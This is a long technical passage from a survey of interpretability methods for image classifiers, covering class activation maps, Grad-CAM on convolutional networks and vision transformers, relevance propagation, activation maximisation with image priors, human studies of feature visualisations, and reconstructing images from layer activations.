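This matters less for some tasks. Sixt and colleagues give the example of Alzheimer's disease, where local features of a brain scan predict the diagnosis and the scan contains little conflicting evidence. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading maps from modified backward rules as showing which input information a decision uses, rather than as a score for each input. Read this way, the maps can still help reveal that a network relies on a spurious cue, but their values no longer divide the class score.

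### Class activation maps

The mixing does no harm if the calculation stops before it starts. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, divide the score among the cells of the last convolutional layer and go no further. Their method, class activation mapping, requires a network that sums or averages each of the last feature maps over all positions and computes the class scores directly from the results. If fₖ(x, y) is the activation of channel k at one cell and wₖᶜ the weight from that channel to class c, then

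S_c = Σₖ wₖᶜ Σₓ,ᵧ fₖ(x, y) = Σₓ,ᵧ M_c(x, y), where M_c(x, y) = Σₖ wₖᶜ fₖ(x, y)

The values in the class activation map M_c add up to the score for class c if the final layer has no bias. Suppose there are four cells and two channels, one for fur with activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and one for wheels with (0, 0, 0, 2). The weights for "dog" are 1 and −1, so its map is (4, 0, 0, −2). The weights for "car" are −0.5 and 2, so its map is (−2, 0, 0, 4). Both scores are 2, but the "dog" map is highest in the first cell and the "car" map is highest in the last.

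VGG-16 ends in fully connected layers, so Zhou and colleagues removed these, added a convolutional layer and an averaging step, and trained the network further on 1.3 million images. The map therefore explains the altered network and is not a post-hoc explanation of the original. The change raised VGG's top-1 error from 31.2% to 33.4%, and AlexNet's from 42.6% to 51.1%.

Zhou and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects. Their best system had an error of 37.1% on the ImageNet localisation test, compared with 46.4% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. They also tested GoogLeNet, which already ends in averaging. On the validation images, the original network, with a 7 by 7 grid, had an error of 49.3%, compared with 43.0% for a version with some layers removed to give a 14 by 14 grid. They attribute the difference to the coarser grid, but the shortened version also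 had a new layer added and was trained further.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to alter the network. They replace the final weights with gradients, so the layers after the feature maps can have any form as long as the score is differentiable. Let A be the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, with Z cells each, and y_c the score for class c. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the cells to get one weight per channel, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

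αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ,ⱼ ∂y_c / ∂Aᵢⱼᵏ

L_c = ReLU( Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ )

In a network that ends in averaging, every cell of a channel has the same gradient, so αₖᶜ equals the class weight up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM then gives the positive part of the class activation map. In other networks, the weights are a linear approximation, and the map may not add up to the score. The backward pass can stop at the last convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM takes less computation than a gradient map.

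The table shows the errors when Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes. Unlike class activation mapping, Grad-CAM leaves the network's accuracy unchanged.

| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, VGG-16 | 61.1% | 51.5% | 30.4% |
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 56.5% | 46.4% | 30.4% |
| Class activation map, altered VGG-16 | 57.2% | 45.1% | 33.4% |

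Both formulas produce one number per cell of the last convolutional layer. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is a 14 by 14 grid in VGG-16, taken before the last pooling step, and a 7 by 7 grid in ResNet-50 and many later classifiers. Each cell of the 7 by 7 grid stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Software enlarges the map by blending neighbouring values, which makes it look smooth but adds no detail. Class activation maps and Grad-CAM maps are therefore coarse, whereas the deconvnet and guided backpropagation give a value for every pixel. An earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that in ResNets the resulting maps distinguished classes less well.

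Guided Grad-CAM recovers detail by enlarging the Grad-CAM map and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation picture. For a photo of a tabby beside a dog, the result for the tabby class shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog. But only the Grad-CAM map depends strongly on the class. The lines within each region come from guided backpropagation, so all the doubts about that method apply to them.

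### Vision transformers

Many current image networks are vision transformers, which repeatedly mix information between image patches through attention. In the original design, the class score comes from an extra token that belongs to no patch. The final patch tokens therefore don't affect the score and get no gradient, so Grad-CAM has to use an earlier point in the network. Researchers often don't say which definition of Grad-CAM for transformers they follow, and *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published uses, lists many papers that cite none.

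*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact outlines of the objects. In the table, the first number in each cell is how often the map's highest point fell inside a box around the object. The second is the share of the map's total value inside the outline.

| Map | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
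|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 98%, 58% | 93%, 56% | 100%, 51% | 55%, 27% |
| VarGrad | 98%, 58% | 76%, 40% | 71%, 39% | 92%, 57% |
| Gradient times input | 86%, 44% | 64%, 31% | 67%, 31% | 64%, 39% |
| Gradient | 82%, 44% | 65%, 30% | 62%, 29% | 66%, 38% |
| Chance | 61%, 18% | 61%, 18% | 61%, 18% | 61%, 18% |

ResNet-50 is convolutional and the other three are transformers. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM's perfect score on Swin-B is less impressive than it looks, because the objects are large and central and a random point lands in the box 61% of the time. Only half of the total value of Grad-CAM's map for Swin-B lies on the object. Multiplying the gradient by the input made little difference, but the benchmark used absolute values and so ignored the signs, which are much of what relevance adds.

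Grad-CAM fell below chance on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that this attention spreads information from the whole image to every cell. In support, they found that values in EfficientViT's last feature maps varied about half as much from cell to cell as Swin's, though they checked only 20 images. Rankings of the methods on different networks had an average correlation of 0.35, so a method that does well on ResNet-50 may do badly on another network.

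Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each cell by a ratio of higher derivatives, dropped from 97% on ResNet-50 to 49% on ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the drop to a denominator that can pass through zero when positive and negative terms cancel. Bach and colleagues identified the same weakness in their basic rule.

Reported gains from newer class activation methods for transformers are modest. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) introduces BiCAM, which shows evidence against a class as well as for it. The test removes an image's 196 patches one by one, once starting with the least important and once starting with the most important. The result is the area under the first score curve minus the area under the second. BiCAM scored 0.382, the earlier AGCAM 0.369 and relevance propagation 0.340. BiCAM's lead over AGCAM comes entirely from ranking the unimportant patches better, since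 AGCAM did slightly better when the most important patches were removed first.

Relevance propagation needs a rule for every kind of layer, and attention layers need new ones. AttnLRP provides these rules for the original vision transformer, where the highest point of its relevance map fell in the box 83% of the time. Its published rules didn't cover the other six transformers in the benchmark, and Captum's relevance propagation didn't run on any of the eight networks.

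A transformer also adds to each patch a list of numbers, called a position embedding, that records where the patch was. Like a bias, this embedding can receive a share of the score that a map of the patches leaves out. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds this share to the map. In its examples of a snake, a bird and a shark, the relevance of position covered the whole animal, while AttnLRP marked only scattered patches. A few examples can't show that the network used the whole animal, and a fuller outline can look better without being more accurate.

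In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) deal with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Their method, GradSkip, divides relevance between the route through the layer and the route around it according to the size of gradient times activation on each. They report 69.39 billion operations per map, less than a fourteenth of what the best-performing rivals need. GradSkip makes all its shares non-negative, so its maps may converge in the way Sixt and colleagues described. But the shares also depend on the class gradient at every layer, which could keep the maps for different classes distinct. Comparing maps for two classes on the same photograph would test this.

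To avoid deriving new rules for each design, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, break transformer layers into four types of operation: linear maps, products of two activations, normalisation or gating, and rearrangement. Each type gets one rule that conserves relevance. When they extended earlier rules to five newer transformers without this scheme, the relevance fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times over. The maps still located objects well, so a localisation test would not have revealed the error.

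For EfficientViT, they report that the highest point of HiLRP's map fell on the object 97% of the time, compared with 55% for Grad-CAM. VarGrad had already reached 92% in the earlier benchmark, so the gain over the best simple method is much smaller. They attribute Grad-CAM's failure to a missing final feature map, but the earlier benchmark, by the same first author, found a 7 by 7 map there.

Conservation is easy to check by adding up the map's values and comparing the total with the output score. This check can detect a broken rule, but passing it is weak evidence that the map is a good explanation. For example, the positive-only rule conserves relevance exactly in a network without biases, yet it gave almost the same explanation for the cat and the spaniel.

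## Synthesising an input that excites one unit

Activation maximisation starts from a blank or random image and adjusts the pixels until a chosen unit responds strongly. Unlike an attribution map, it needs no photograph. An unrestricted search usually produces an image that looks like noise, so practical versions add an image prior, a penalty or learned model that pushes the image towards looking natural. The viewer then has to work out how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the prior.

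A simpler approach is to search a collection of photographs for those that excite the unit most. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, give three reasons to synthesise an image instead. The user may not have photographs like the training data, even a large collection may lack the most informative images, and a photograph mixes several features. For example, if a unit responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, the user can't tell from that photograph whether the grass matters.

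### The objective and one step of the search

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method on small networks trained without labels. They looked for

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where h is the unit's activation before the nonlinearity, ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is the average of that quantity over the training images. Without this limit, the search could raise the activation just by making the image more intense. They started from random pixels, moved the image a little in the direction of the gradient, rescaled it to length ρ, and repeated this until the activation stopped rising.

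A unit in the first layer is linear, so the input that most excites it is its own filter. A unit in the third layer could have many separate maxima, but Erhan and colleagues were surprised to find that most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. Their images were at most 28 by 28 pixels, and the result doesn't carry over fully to ImageNet classifiers. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, started from four random images for one unit and got what look like four different vehicle wheels.

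Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to the class scores of an ImageNet classifier, replacing the fixed length with a penalty. They maximise

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the score for class c and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search starts from an image of zeros. Their network had learned from photographs with the average training image subtracted, so zero stands for that average, and they add it back at the end.

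Each step uses a forward pass to compute the score and a backward pass to compute its gradient at every pixel, then changes the image slightly. The penalty contributes −2λI to the gradient. Suppose an image has two pixels, the score is 3x₁ − x₂, λ is 0.5 and each step moves the image by half the gradient. The full gradient is (3 − x₁, −1 − x₂). From (0, 0) the image moves to (1.5, −0.5), then to (2.25, −0.75), and it approaches the score's weights, (3, −1). Without the penalty, it would move by (1.5, −0.5) at every step and never converge.

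Mahendran and Vedaldi use 300 steps, or about 600 passes, and regard this as a conservative choice. For a hidden unit, the forward and backward passes need not go beyond that unit's layer, so pictures for early layers take less computation. The picture depends on the unit and not on any photograph, so the user has to make it only once. VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional channels, so making one picture for each would take at most about 2.5 million passes. The search needs white-box access to the network.

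### Score or probability

Simonyan and colleagues maximise the class score before the softmax, so that the search can't succeed just by lowering the other scores. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, raising the first score by 0.1 increases the first probability by about 0.022. Lowering the second score by 0.1 increases it by about 0.016, and lowering the third by the same amount increases it by about 0.006. If all three scores change this way, about half of the increase comes from lowering the other two. When Simonyan and colleagues maximised the probability instead, the objects in the pictures stood out less.

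In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) also got better pictures from scores, but suggest the softmax may simply be harder to optimise through. They tried an equivalent objective that is usually easier to optimise and saw no clear improvement, which is weak evidence against their suggestion.

Probabilities may still be useful for telling similar classes apart. When Nguyen and colleagues maximised the scores, their pictures of Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable, but preliminary tests with probabilities gave distinct patterns for the two classes. A class score can rise with any feature of an elephant, whereas the probability rises only with features that favour one kind over the other.

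### Why the raw result looks like noise

Without a prior, the search produces fine-grained, meaningless patterns that excite the unit strongly. Olah and colleagues say nobody fully understands why, but they think pooling and convolutions with a step of more than one pixel play an important part.

For example, on a row of seven pixels, a filter that adds three neighbours and moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. If the score is the sum of the three outputs, the gradient is (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1), because pixels 3 and 5 each count twice. Gradient steps therefore produce stripes, even though the filter weights its three pixels equally. In two dimensions, the same overlap produces a checkerboard.

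These patterns come from the network, since no prior contributed to them. They are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. But they show how the unit responds to inputs that a camera would hardly ever produce, where training on photographs does little to constrain the network. Finding out how the unit responds to photographs requires keeping the search close to them.

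### Smoothness and jitter

Mahendran and Vedaldi penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, a quantity called total variation. Apart from a scaling factor, their penalty is

R(x) = Σ [ (x(v, u+1) − x(v, u))² + (x(v+1, u) − x(v, u))² ]^(β/2)

where v and u number the rows and columns, and the sum also runs over the colours. On a single row of pixels it gives:

| Row | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
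| 0, 0, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 4, 0, 4, 0 | 16 | 64 |

Both versions penalise the stripes heavily. With β = 1, the penalty for a sharp edge is no larger than for a gradual slope, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this setting left isolated spikes in their images. They chose β = 2, which removes the spikes but blurs the picture. Some of the blur in such a picture therefore comes from the prior, and a unit that detects sharp edges will appear to respond most strongly to blurred ones.

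Another technique is jitter, which shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each step. In the middle of a long row, the striped gradient is 1, 2, 1, 2. Shifting the image by one pixel turns it into 2, 1, 2, 1, and the two average to 1.5 at every pixel. Jitter therefore cancels patterns that depend on the exact position of the network's grid but keeps larger structures. It adds less to the picture than a smoothness penalty does, because it only requires that the unit still respond after a small shift, as it would to a real object.

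With both remedies, the class images for AlexNet and two VGG networks contain recognisable beaks, feathers and frog skin, but the objects are fragmented and scrambled. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the networks tolerate large changes in pose and missing parts. This is plausible, since a smoothness penalty would not by itself break up an object. However, the objective does not limit the image to one object, so the score may rise with each additional beak. For channels in the convolutional layers, Mahendran and Vedaldi deliberately avoided selecting the clearest examples, and most of the patterns had no obvious meaning.

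### Searching in frequencies

Olah and colleagues search over the strengths of the waves in the image's Fourier transform instead of its pixels. They give coarse waves a larger scale w than fine ones, so that coarse patterns change faster. The strength of a wave is x = wz, where w is fixed and the search changes z. If the gradient for x is g, then the gradient for z is wg, so a step of size η changes z by ηwg and x by ηw²g. For the same g, a wave with w = 1 changes 16 times as fast as one with w = ¼. They also adjust for the way colours vary together in the training images.

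This makes fine detail slow to appear, so an unfinished search will contain less of it, although any image is still possible and the best image is still the same. Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps, or about 5,120 passes, and noticed that the activation kept rising in far longer searches. The choice of when to stop therefore acts as part of the prior. They also jittered, scaled and rotated the image slightly at every step.

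A clear picture can still show only part of what excites a unit. One of their pictures contained eyes and the downward curve of a dog's forehead, so the unit seemed to detect the top of a dog's head. They then synthesised several images at once, adding a term that rewards differences between them. Some had no eyes and one had an upward curve, but all had fur. Photographs that excited the unit broadly confirmed that it responds to fur, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

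Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. The extra term can also produce features unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes, so Olah and colleagues recommend checking the results against photographs.

### A learned generator

Nguyen and colleagues restrict the search to images that a second network can produce. Their generator turns the code of a fully connected layer in CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet, into an image. Its training included a third network that tried to tell its images from photographs. The method then looks for the code y that maximises

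Φ_h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where G is the generator and Φ_h the activation of the unit under study. Each step sends the gradient through the classifier to the image and on through the generator to the code. Both networks stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues also keep every entry of the code within the range that real photographs produce.

Because the pictures look almost real, their origin is more doubtful than with any of the simpler priors. To address this doubt, Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers with 2,000 classes each. Half of the classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs and the other half contained altered ones. For one classifier, the altered photographs were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order; for another, their colour channels were swapped; for the third, they were blurred. With the same generator, the pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects,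 false colours and washed-out detail, while those for the ordinary classes often showed whole, sharp objects.

This is good evidence that the generator doesn't impose its typical version of an object when a unit responds clearly more to a different one. It is weaker evidence about features that don't affect the unit's response. If a unit responds to a mower but not to its surroundings, the generator still has to fill in the surroundings, and it learned from photographs in which mowers often stand on grass. Nguyen and colleagues interpret grass in the synthesised picture as a sign that the unit responds to grass. Covering the grass in real photographs would test this more directly.

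The generator also makes it harder to compare networks. Images were best for CaffeNet and worse for GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet, which differ more from the network whose codes the generator was trained on. A poor image for a ResNet unit may therefore come from a mismatch with the generator, although Nguyen and colleagues mention that gradients may also pass less well through deeper networks.

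They chose the penalty, number of steps and step size that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between how strongly an image excited its unit and how recognisable it was. When researchers tune a method by eye, their taste also becomes part of the prior.

### Fixing the strength of every frequency

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the method of Olah and colleagues breaks down on newer networks. They used it to make pictures for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and compared the average strength of each frequency in these pictures with that in ImageNet photographs. The synthesised pictures contained far too much fine detail. The older networks LeNet and VGG had not shown this problem.

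The MACO method writes each wave that makes up the image as r·e^(iφ), where the magnitude r is its strength and the phase φ its position. It fixes each r at that wave's average over ImageNet and searches only for the phases. For a single wave along a row of pixels, r·cos(ωu + φ), the search can slide the wave sideways but can't make it stronger. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the search still controls most of what a viewer would recognise. At each step, MACO also adds a little noise and passes a random crop of the image to the network. It uses 256 steps, or about 512 passes, and needs photographs only once, to compute the average magnitudes.

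MACO has an advantage over a learned generator because its prior is easy to state. Half the numbers that describe the picture come from ImageNet and the other half from the search. However, this prior prevents MACO from producing a picture with strong, fine stripes across the entire image, even for a unit that responds to them. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a spurious feature may require an image that departs from the spectrum of natural photographs.

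They measured how the random changes to the image affect the class score of FlexiViT, a vision transformer. The last column gives the distance, measured by another network, between the pictures and photographs of the same classes.

| Version | Class score | Distance from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| MACO, with no crops or noise | 11.7 | 325 |
| MACO, with noise only | 8.2 | 299 |
| MACO, with crops and noise | 5.1 | 208 |
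| Olah and colleagues, with no transformations | 12.4 | 313 |
| Olah and colleagues, with transformations | 3.2 | 259 |

In both methods, the changes made the pictures look more like photographs but cut the score by more than half. Other images therefore excite the unit far more than the readable ones do.

Other classifiers also recognised the MACO pictures more often. VGG-16 assigned the intended class to 90% of the MACO pictures made from a ResNet, compared with 20% of those made with the method of Olah and colleagues. For pictures made from a vision transformer, the figures were 50% and 30%. The MACO pictures evidently contain features that several networks associate with the class. But classifiers trained on photographs should do better on images with a photographic spectrum anyway, so part of the gain may come from the prior.

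### Combinations of units

Some units respond to both cats and cars, so a single unit may be the wrong thing to visualise. The same search can instead maximise a weighted sum of activations, v·a(x), where a(x) is the list of the layer's activations for input x and v is a list of weights. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 maximises a single unit, as before. Olah and colleagues added a unit for black-and-white images to one for mosaics and obtained a black-and-white mosaic. They also tried random weights, and the pictures often seemed meaningful, though less often than those of single units.

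Fel and colleagues choose the weights with CRAFT, a method that breaks a network's activations down into a small number of recurring patterns called concepts. They applied it to all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a ResNet-50 and used MACO to make a picture of each concept. They put the best-matching patches of real photographs beside each picture so that viewers can check their interpretation and avoid reading too much into the synthesised image.

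### What people learn from the pictures

If a picture shows what a unit responds to, it should help a person predict the unit's response to a new photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with channels from many layers of GoogLeNet. Participants saw reference images for one channel and then chose which of two new photographs excited it strongly. The references were either pictures made with Olah and colleagues' method or ImageNet photographs that excited the channel. The first experiment had ten participants and the second had 23.

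| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Several synthesised pictures | 82% ± 4 |
| Several photographs | 92% ± 2 |
| One synthesised picture | 65% ± 5 |
| One photograph | 73% ± 4 |

People without reference images did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The synthesised pictures clearly helped, but photographs helped more. When they answered correctly, people who saw photographs were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experts did no better than lay people. Borowski and colleagues also compared channels that looked especially easy to interpret with randomly chosen ones, and found a small difference that was not statistically significant.

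They deliberately made the task easy by choosing new photographs from the two extremes of activation, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to typical performance. The design may also favour photographs. If a channel responds to mowers, the reference photographs and the correct answer may both contain grass, and a person can match the grass without learning anything about the channel. Matching the grass is enough to predict the response to another ordinary photograph, but not to know what causes that response.

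Fel and colleagues adapted a 2021 task by Zimmermann and colleagues to remove much of this advantage. Participants see the same photograph twice, with a square covering a different part each time, and choose the version they think excites the unit more. Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. Each person saw one kind of picture, or none, and answered 57 questions about 19 classes in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

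MACO pictures without a mask multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with no pictures. Someone who would have been right 60% of the time without pictures would be right about 79% of the time with them. With a mask, which fades out the areas that the search hardly changed, the factor was 2.0, which was not significantly different. The pictures of Olah and colleagues did not help significantly. The vision transformer was the hardest network to predict.

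This is the better evidence that a synthesised picture can convey what a unit responds to, but it covers only class scores, and people already know the objects in those classes. In a pilot study with 42 people, those who saw no pictures were right 83% of the time, because one of the two squares often covered only background. Fel and colleagues moved that square for the main study. They did not include a group that saw photographs, so the study does not show whether MACO would beat photographs, which had beaten the older method.

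### When the picture and the unit disagree

For a linear unit, the synthesised image shows everything about the unit except its constant term. In the two-pixel example, the search recovered the weights (3, −1), which are enough to calculate how the score changes for any other image. For a nonlinear unit, the synthesised image may not show how the unit responds to other images. For example, a unit's activation could be the larger of 5a and 4b, where a and b measure how much fur and how much wheel an image contains. With a penalty on the image's intensity, the best image contains only fur. A photograph of a wheel can reach 80% of the activation that fur produces, but the synthesised image gives no sign that the unit responds to wheels.

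A person could also build a network whose pictures mislead on purpose. Let A(x) be a unit that detects faces and B(x) one that detects flowers, both with values between 0 and 100. Let n(x) be 0 for photographs and 1 for the images that arise during a search. Such a detector is feasible because, as Fel and colleagues found, the two kinds of image can have quite different spectra. The altered unit computes

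ReLU(A(x) − 100·n(x)) + ReLU(B(x) − 100·(1 − n(x)))

| Input | n | First term | Second term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0 | A(x) | 0 | A(x) |
| Image during the search | 1 | 0 | B(x) | B(x) |

The unit still detects faces in every photograph, so the network's accuracy stays the same. During the search, only the second term has a gradient, so the picture shows flowers. MACO would get past a detector that looks for too much fine detail, but a new detector could look for images whose magnitudes all equal the ImageNet average, since such images are unusual.

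One reply is that deliberate deception requires someone who can alter the network and has a reason to do so, and ordinary training involves no such person. Such deception is therefore mainly a concern for auditors who examine a network supplied by someone else. However, noise can also excite units in a network that nobody has tampered with, which shows that a network's responses to synthesised images can reveal little about its responses to photographs.

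A user with white-box access can check for this by comparing the earlier units that are active for the synthesised picture with those active for the photographs that excite the unit most. In the altered network, the picture and the photographs would excite the unit through different earlier units. A user can also use the picture to make a prediction about real inputs and test it. Nguyen and colleagues synthesised short videos for a network that recognises human activities and noticed that the frames didn't follow on smoothly, which suggested that their order made no difference. When they shuffled the frames of a real video, the network's classification hardly changed.

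## Reconstructing an image from a layer's activations

Unlike activation maximisation, code inversion deals with a whole layer at once. It looks for an image that reproduces the layer's code for a given photograph. Many images can produce nearly the same code, so every inversion method needs a way to choose among them, which affects what the reconstructed image seems to show.

### Searching for a matching image

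Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the image's code matches that of the photograph. They minimise

‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁ Σ |xᵢ|⁶ + λ₂ R(x)

where Φ₀ is the photograph's code, Φ(σx) is the code of the candidate image, and σ is a constant that scales the candidate to the usual intensity of a photograph. The first term is the squared distance between the two codes, relative to the size of the target. If the target is (3, 4) and the candidate gives (3, 3), it equals 1/25, or 0.04. Dividing by ‖Φ₀‖² keeps this term on a similar scale for every layer.

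The other two terms form the image prior. The sixth-power term keeps pixel values within a normal range, because doubling a value multiplies its penalty by 64. R is the total variation penalty from the previous section.

Each step uses momentum, which means that it also continues part of the previous step:

μ ← 0.9μ − η∇E, then x ← x + μ

Here E is the whole objective, ∇E its gradient and η the step size. If the gradient stays the same, the steps grow to ten times their initial size. If it changes sign at every step, they shrink to about half. The search takes a few hundred steps. In their 2016 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi followed the usual 300 steps with 50 smaller ones, for a total of about 700 passes through the network, counting forward and backward passes separately. The search needs white-box access to the network, but it uses only the code from the photograph.

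### Why plain total variation leaves spikes

Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the spikes that appear when the exponent β is 1 to subsampling, because after pooling or a convolution with a large stride, the code can depend heavily on some pixels and hardly at all on their neighbours.

Suppose matching a layer's activations requires a value of 4 at one pixel of a black image, and the layer doesn't respond to the pixels around it. The search can leave the neighbours black or set the four adjacent pixels to 1 to soften the spot.

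| Spot | Penalty with β = 1 | Penalty with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixel of 4 | 13.7 | 64 |
| Pixel of 4 with four neighbours of 1 | 18.8 | 48 |

With β = 1, the penalty depends on the height of a spot and the length of its boundary, so the smallest spot has the lowest penalty. With β = 2, steep changes add much more to the penalty, so the softer spot has the lowest.

### The error at each layer

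Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 ImageNet photographs from each layer of a copy of AlexNet. They measured error as the distance between the reconstruction's code and the target code, divided by the average distance between the codes of two different photographs. An error of 100% would mean that the reconstruction was no closer to its target than an unrelated photograph. The strongest smoothing penalty in the table is 100 times the weakest.

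| Layer | Weakest smoothing | Strongest smoothing | Setting they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 10.0% | 40.8% | 10.0% |
| Convolution 2 | 12.4% | 39.7% | 12.4% |
| Convolution 3 | 14.5% | 25.6% | 14.4% |
| Convolution 4 | 14.9% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| Convolution 5 | 12.6% | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| Fully connected 6 | 12.4% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| Fully connected 7 | 12.8% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Fully connected 8 (class scores) | 5.3% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

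For the deeper layers, the strongest smoothing was chosen so that a person could read the pictures, although it raised the error. With much weaker smoothing, the search still matched the codes very accurately, but the images barely resembled photographs. A close match between codes therefore doesn't show that the image looks like the original.

The low error at the last layer is also easy to misread, because the search can adjust 154,587 numbers in the input image to match only 1,000 in that layer. The reconstructed images give a better idea of what information remains at each layer. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers look like increasingly fuzzy copies of the photograph. Those from the fully connected layers contain similar parts in a different arrangement. For example, one photograph of a flamingo was reconstructed as several flamingos of different sizes.

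To check whether these rearranged pictures were just failed searches, Mahendran and Vedaldi repeated the search from 24 random starts for each of 24 photographs. Except at the strongest smoothing, the errors for any one photograph varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less. In most cases, with a suitable setting for each layer, the network also gave the reconstruction the same label as the photograph more than 80% of the time. The different pictures are therefore nearly equivalent for the network, so comparing them shows what a layer ignores. In reconstructions of an abstract pattern from VGG-16, for example, the texture stayed the same while the positions and colours of individual patches changed.

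The same search can also be used to match just part of a code. AlexNet divides the channels of its early layers into two groups. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each group alone, one gave blurred areas of colour and the other gave sharp edges in light and dark, although nobody had designed the groups to differ in this way.

### A network trained to invert

Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced the search with a second network f, trained on pairs of photographs and codes. Training minimises the average of ‖x − f(φ)‖², where x is a photograph and φ its code. The best possible output for a code is the average of all photographs that could have produced it, weighted by how common they are. If a code fits a black dog on the left and the same dog on the right equally well, the average shows a grey dog in both places, so blur indicates details that the code does not determine.

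Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate inverter for each layer of AlexNet, with between 15 and 60 passes through the ImageNet training set. A trained inverter reconstructs an image in about 5 milliseconds on a graphics card, compared with the 6 seconds they cite for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. The 6 seconds may not refer to AlexNet, because Mahendran and Vedaldi reported 60 seconds on an ordinary processor, and a tenfold gain from a graphics card, for inverting HOG, an older image description that counts the directions of edges in small cells.

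The trained inverters recovered colours and the rough positions of objects even from the last layer, where the search had lost both. So a property missing from one method's pictures may still be present in the code. The search can return any image whose activations are close enough to the target, whereas the trained inverter can use faint traces of colour and position because it has learned from more than a million examples.

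A trained inverter can fill in colours that the code doesn't contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed HOG from greyscale images and trained a network to produce colour pictures from it. The network often made grass green and the sky blue, and occasionally produced a wrong colour. To test whether AlexNet's class scores contain colour, they therefore took a photograph of a red apple, made green and blue versions, and inverted the scores for each. The inverter recovered the colours precisely. Blue apples are rare in photographs, so this is good evidence that the colour came from the scores and not from what the inverter had learned about apples.

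To estimate how much information AlexNet loses because it was trained to classify images, they also trained its layers together with the inverter to reproduce images. Reconstructions from the fifth convolutional layer were then almost perfect, and those from the fully connected layers were much less blurred. Both versions have the same architecture, so the difference is due to the training objective rather than the size of the layers.

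### Errors on codes and errors on pixels

Dosovitskiy and Brox measured error as the distance between the reconstruction's pixels and the photograph's. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the distance between the two images' codes, because they wanted images that differ from the photograph but have the same code. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and one can rise while the other falls.

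For example, let x be the difference in brightness between two neighbouring pixels, and let a layer compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. Suppose photographs with x = 3 and x = −3 are equally common. The layer outputs 3 for both.

| Reconstruction | Its code | Error on the code | Error on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search ends at 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Search ends at −3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Trained inverter gives the average, 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

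The search always matches the code, which the average misses completely. But if the search is equally likely to end at either value, its mean squared error on x is 18, twice the trained inverter's 9.

Results for HOG show the same effect in practice. Each study compared its own method with HOGgle, an earlier trained inverter for HOG.

| Method | Error on codes, from Mahendran and Vedaldi | Error on pixels, from Dosovitskiy and Brox |
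|---|---|---|
| HOGgle | 66% | 61% |
| Search | 28% | 63% |
| Dosovitskiy and Brox's inverter | not measured | 24% |

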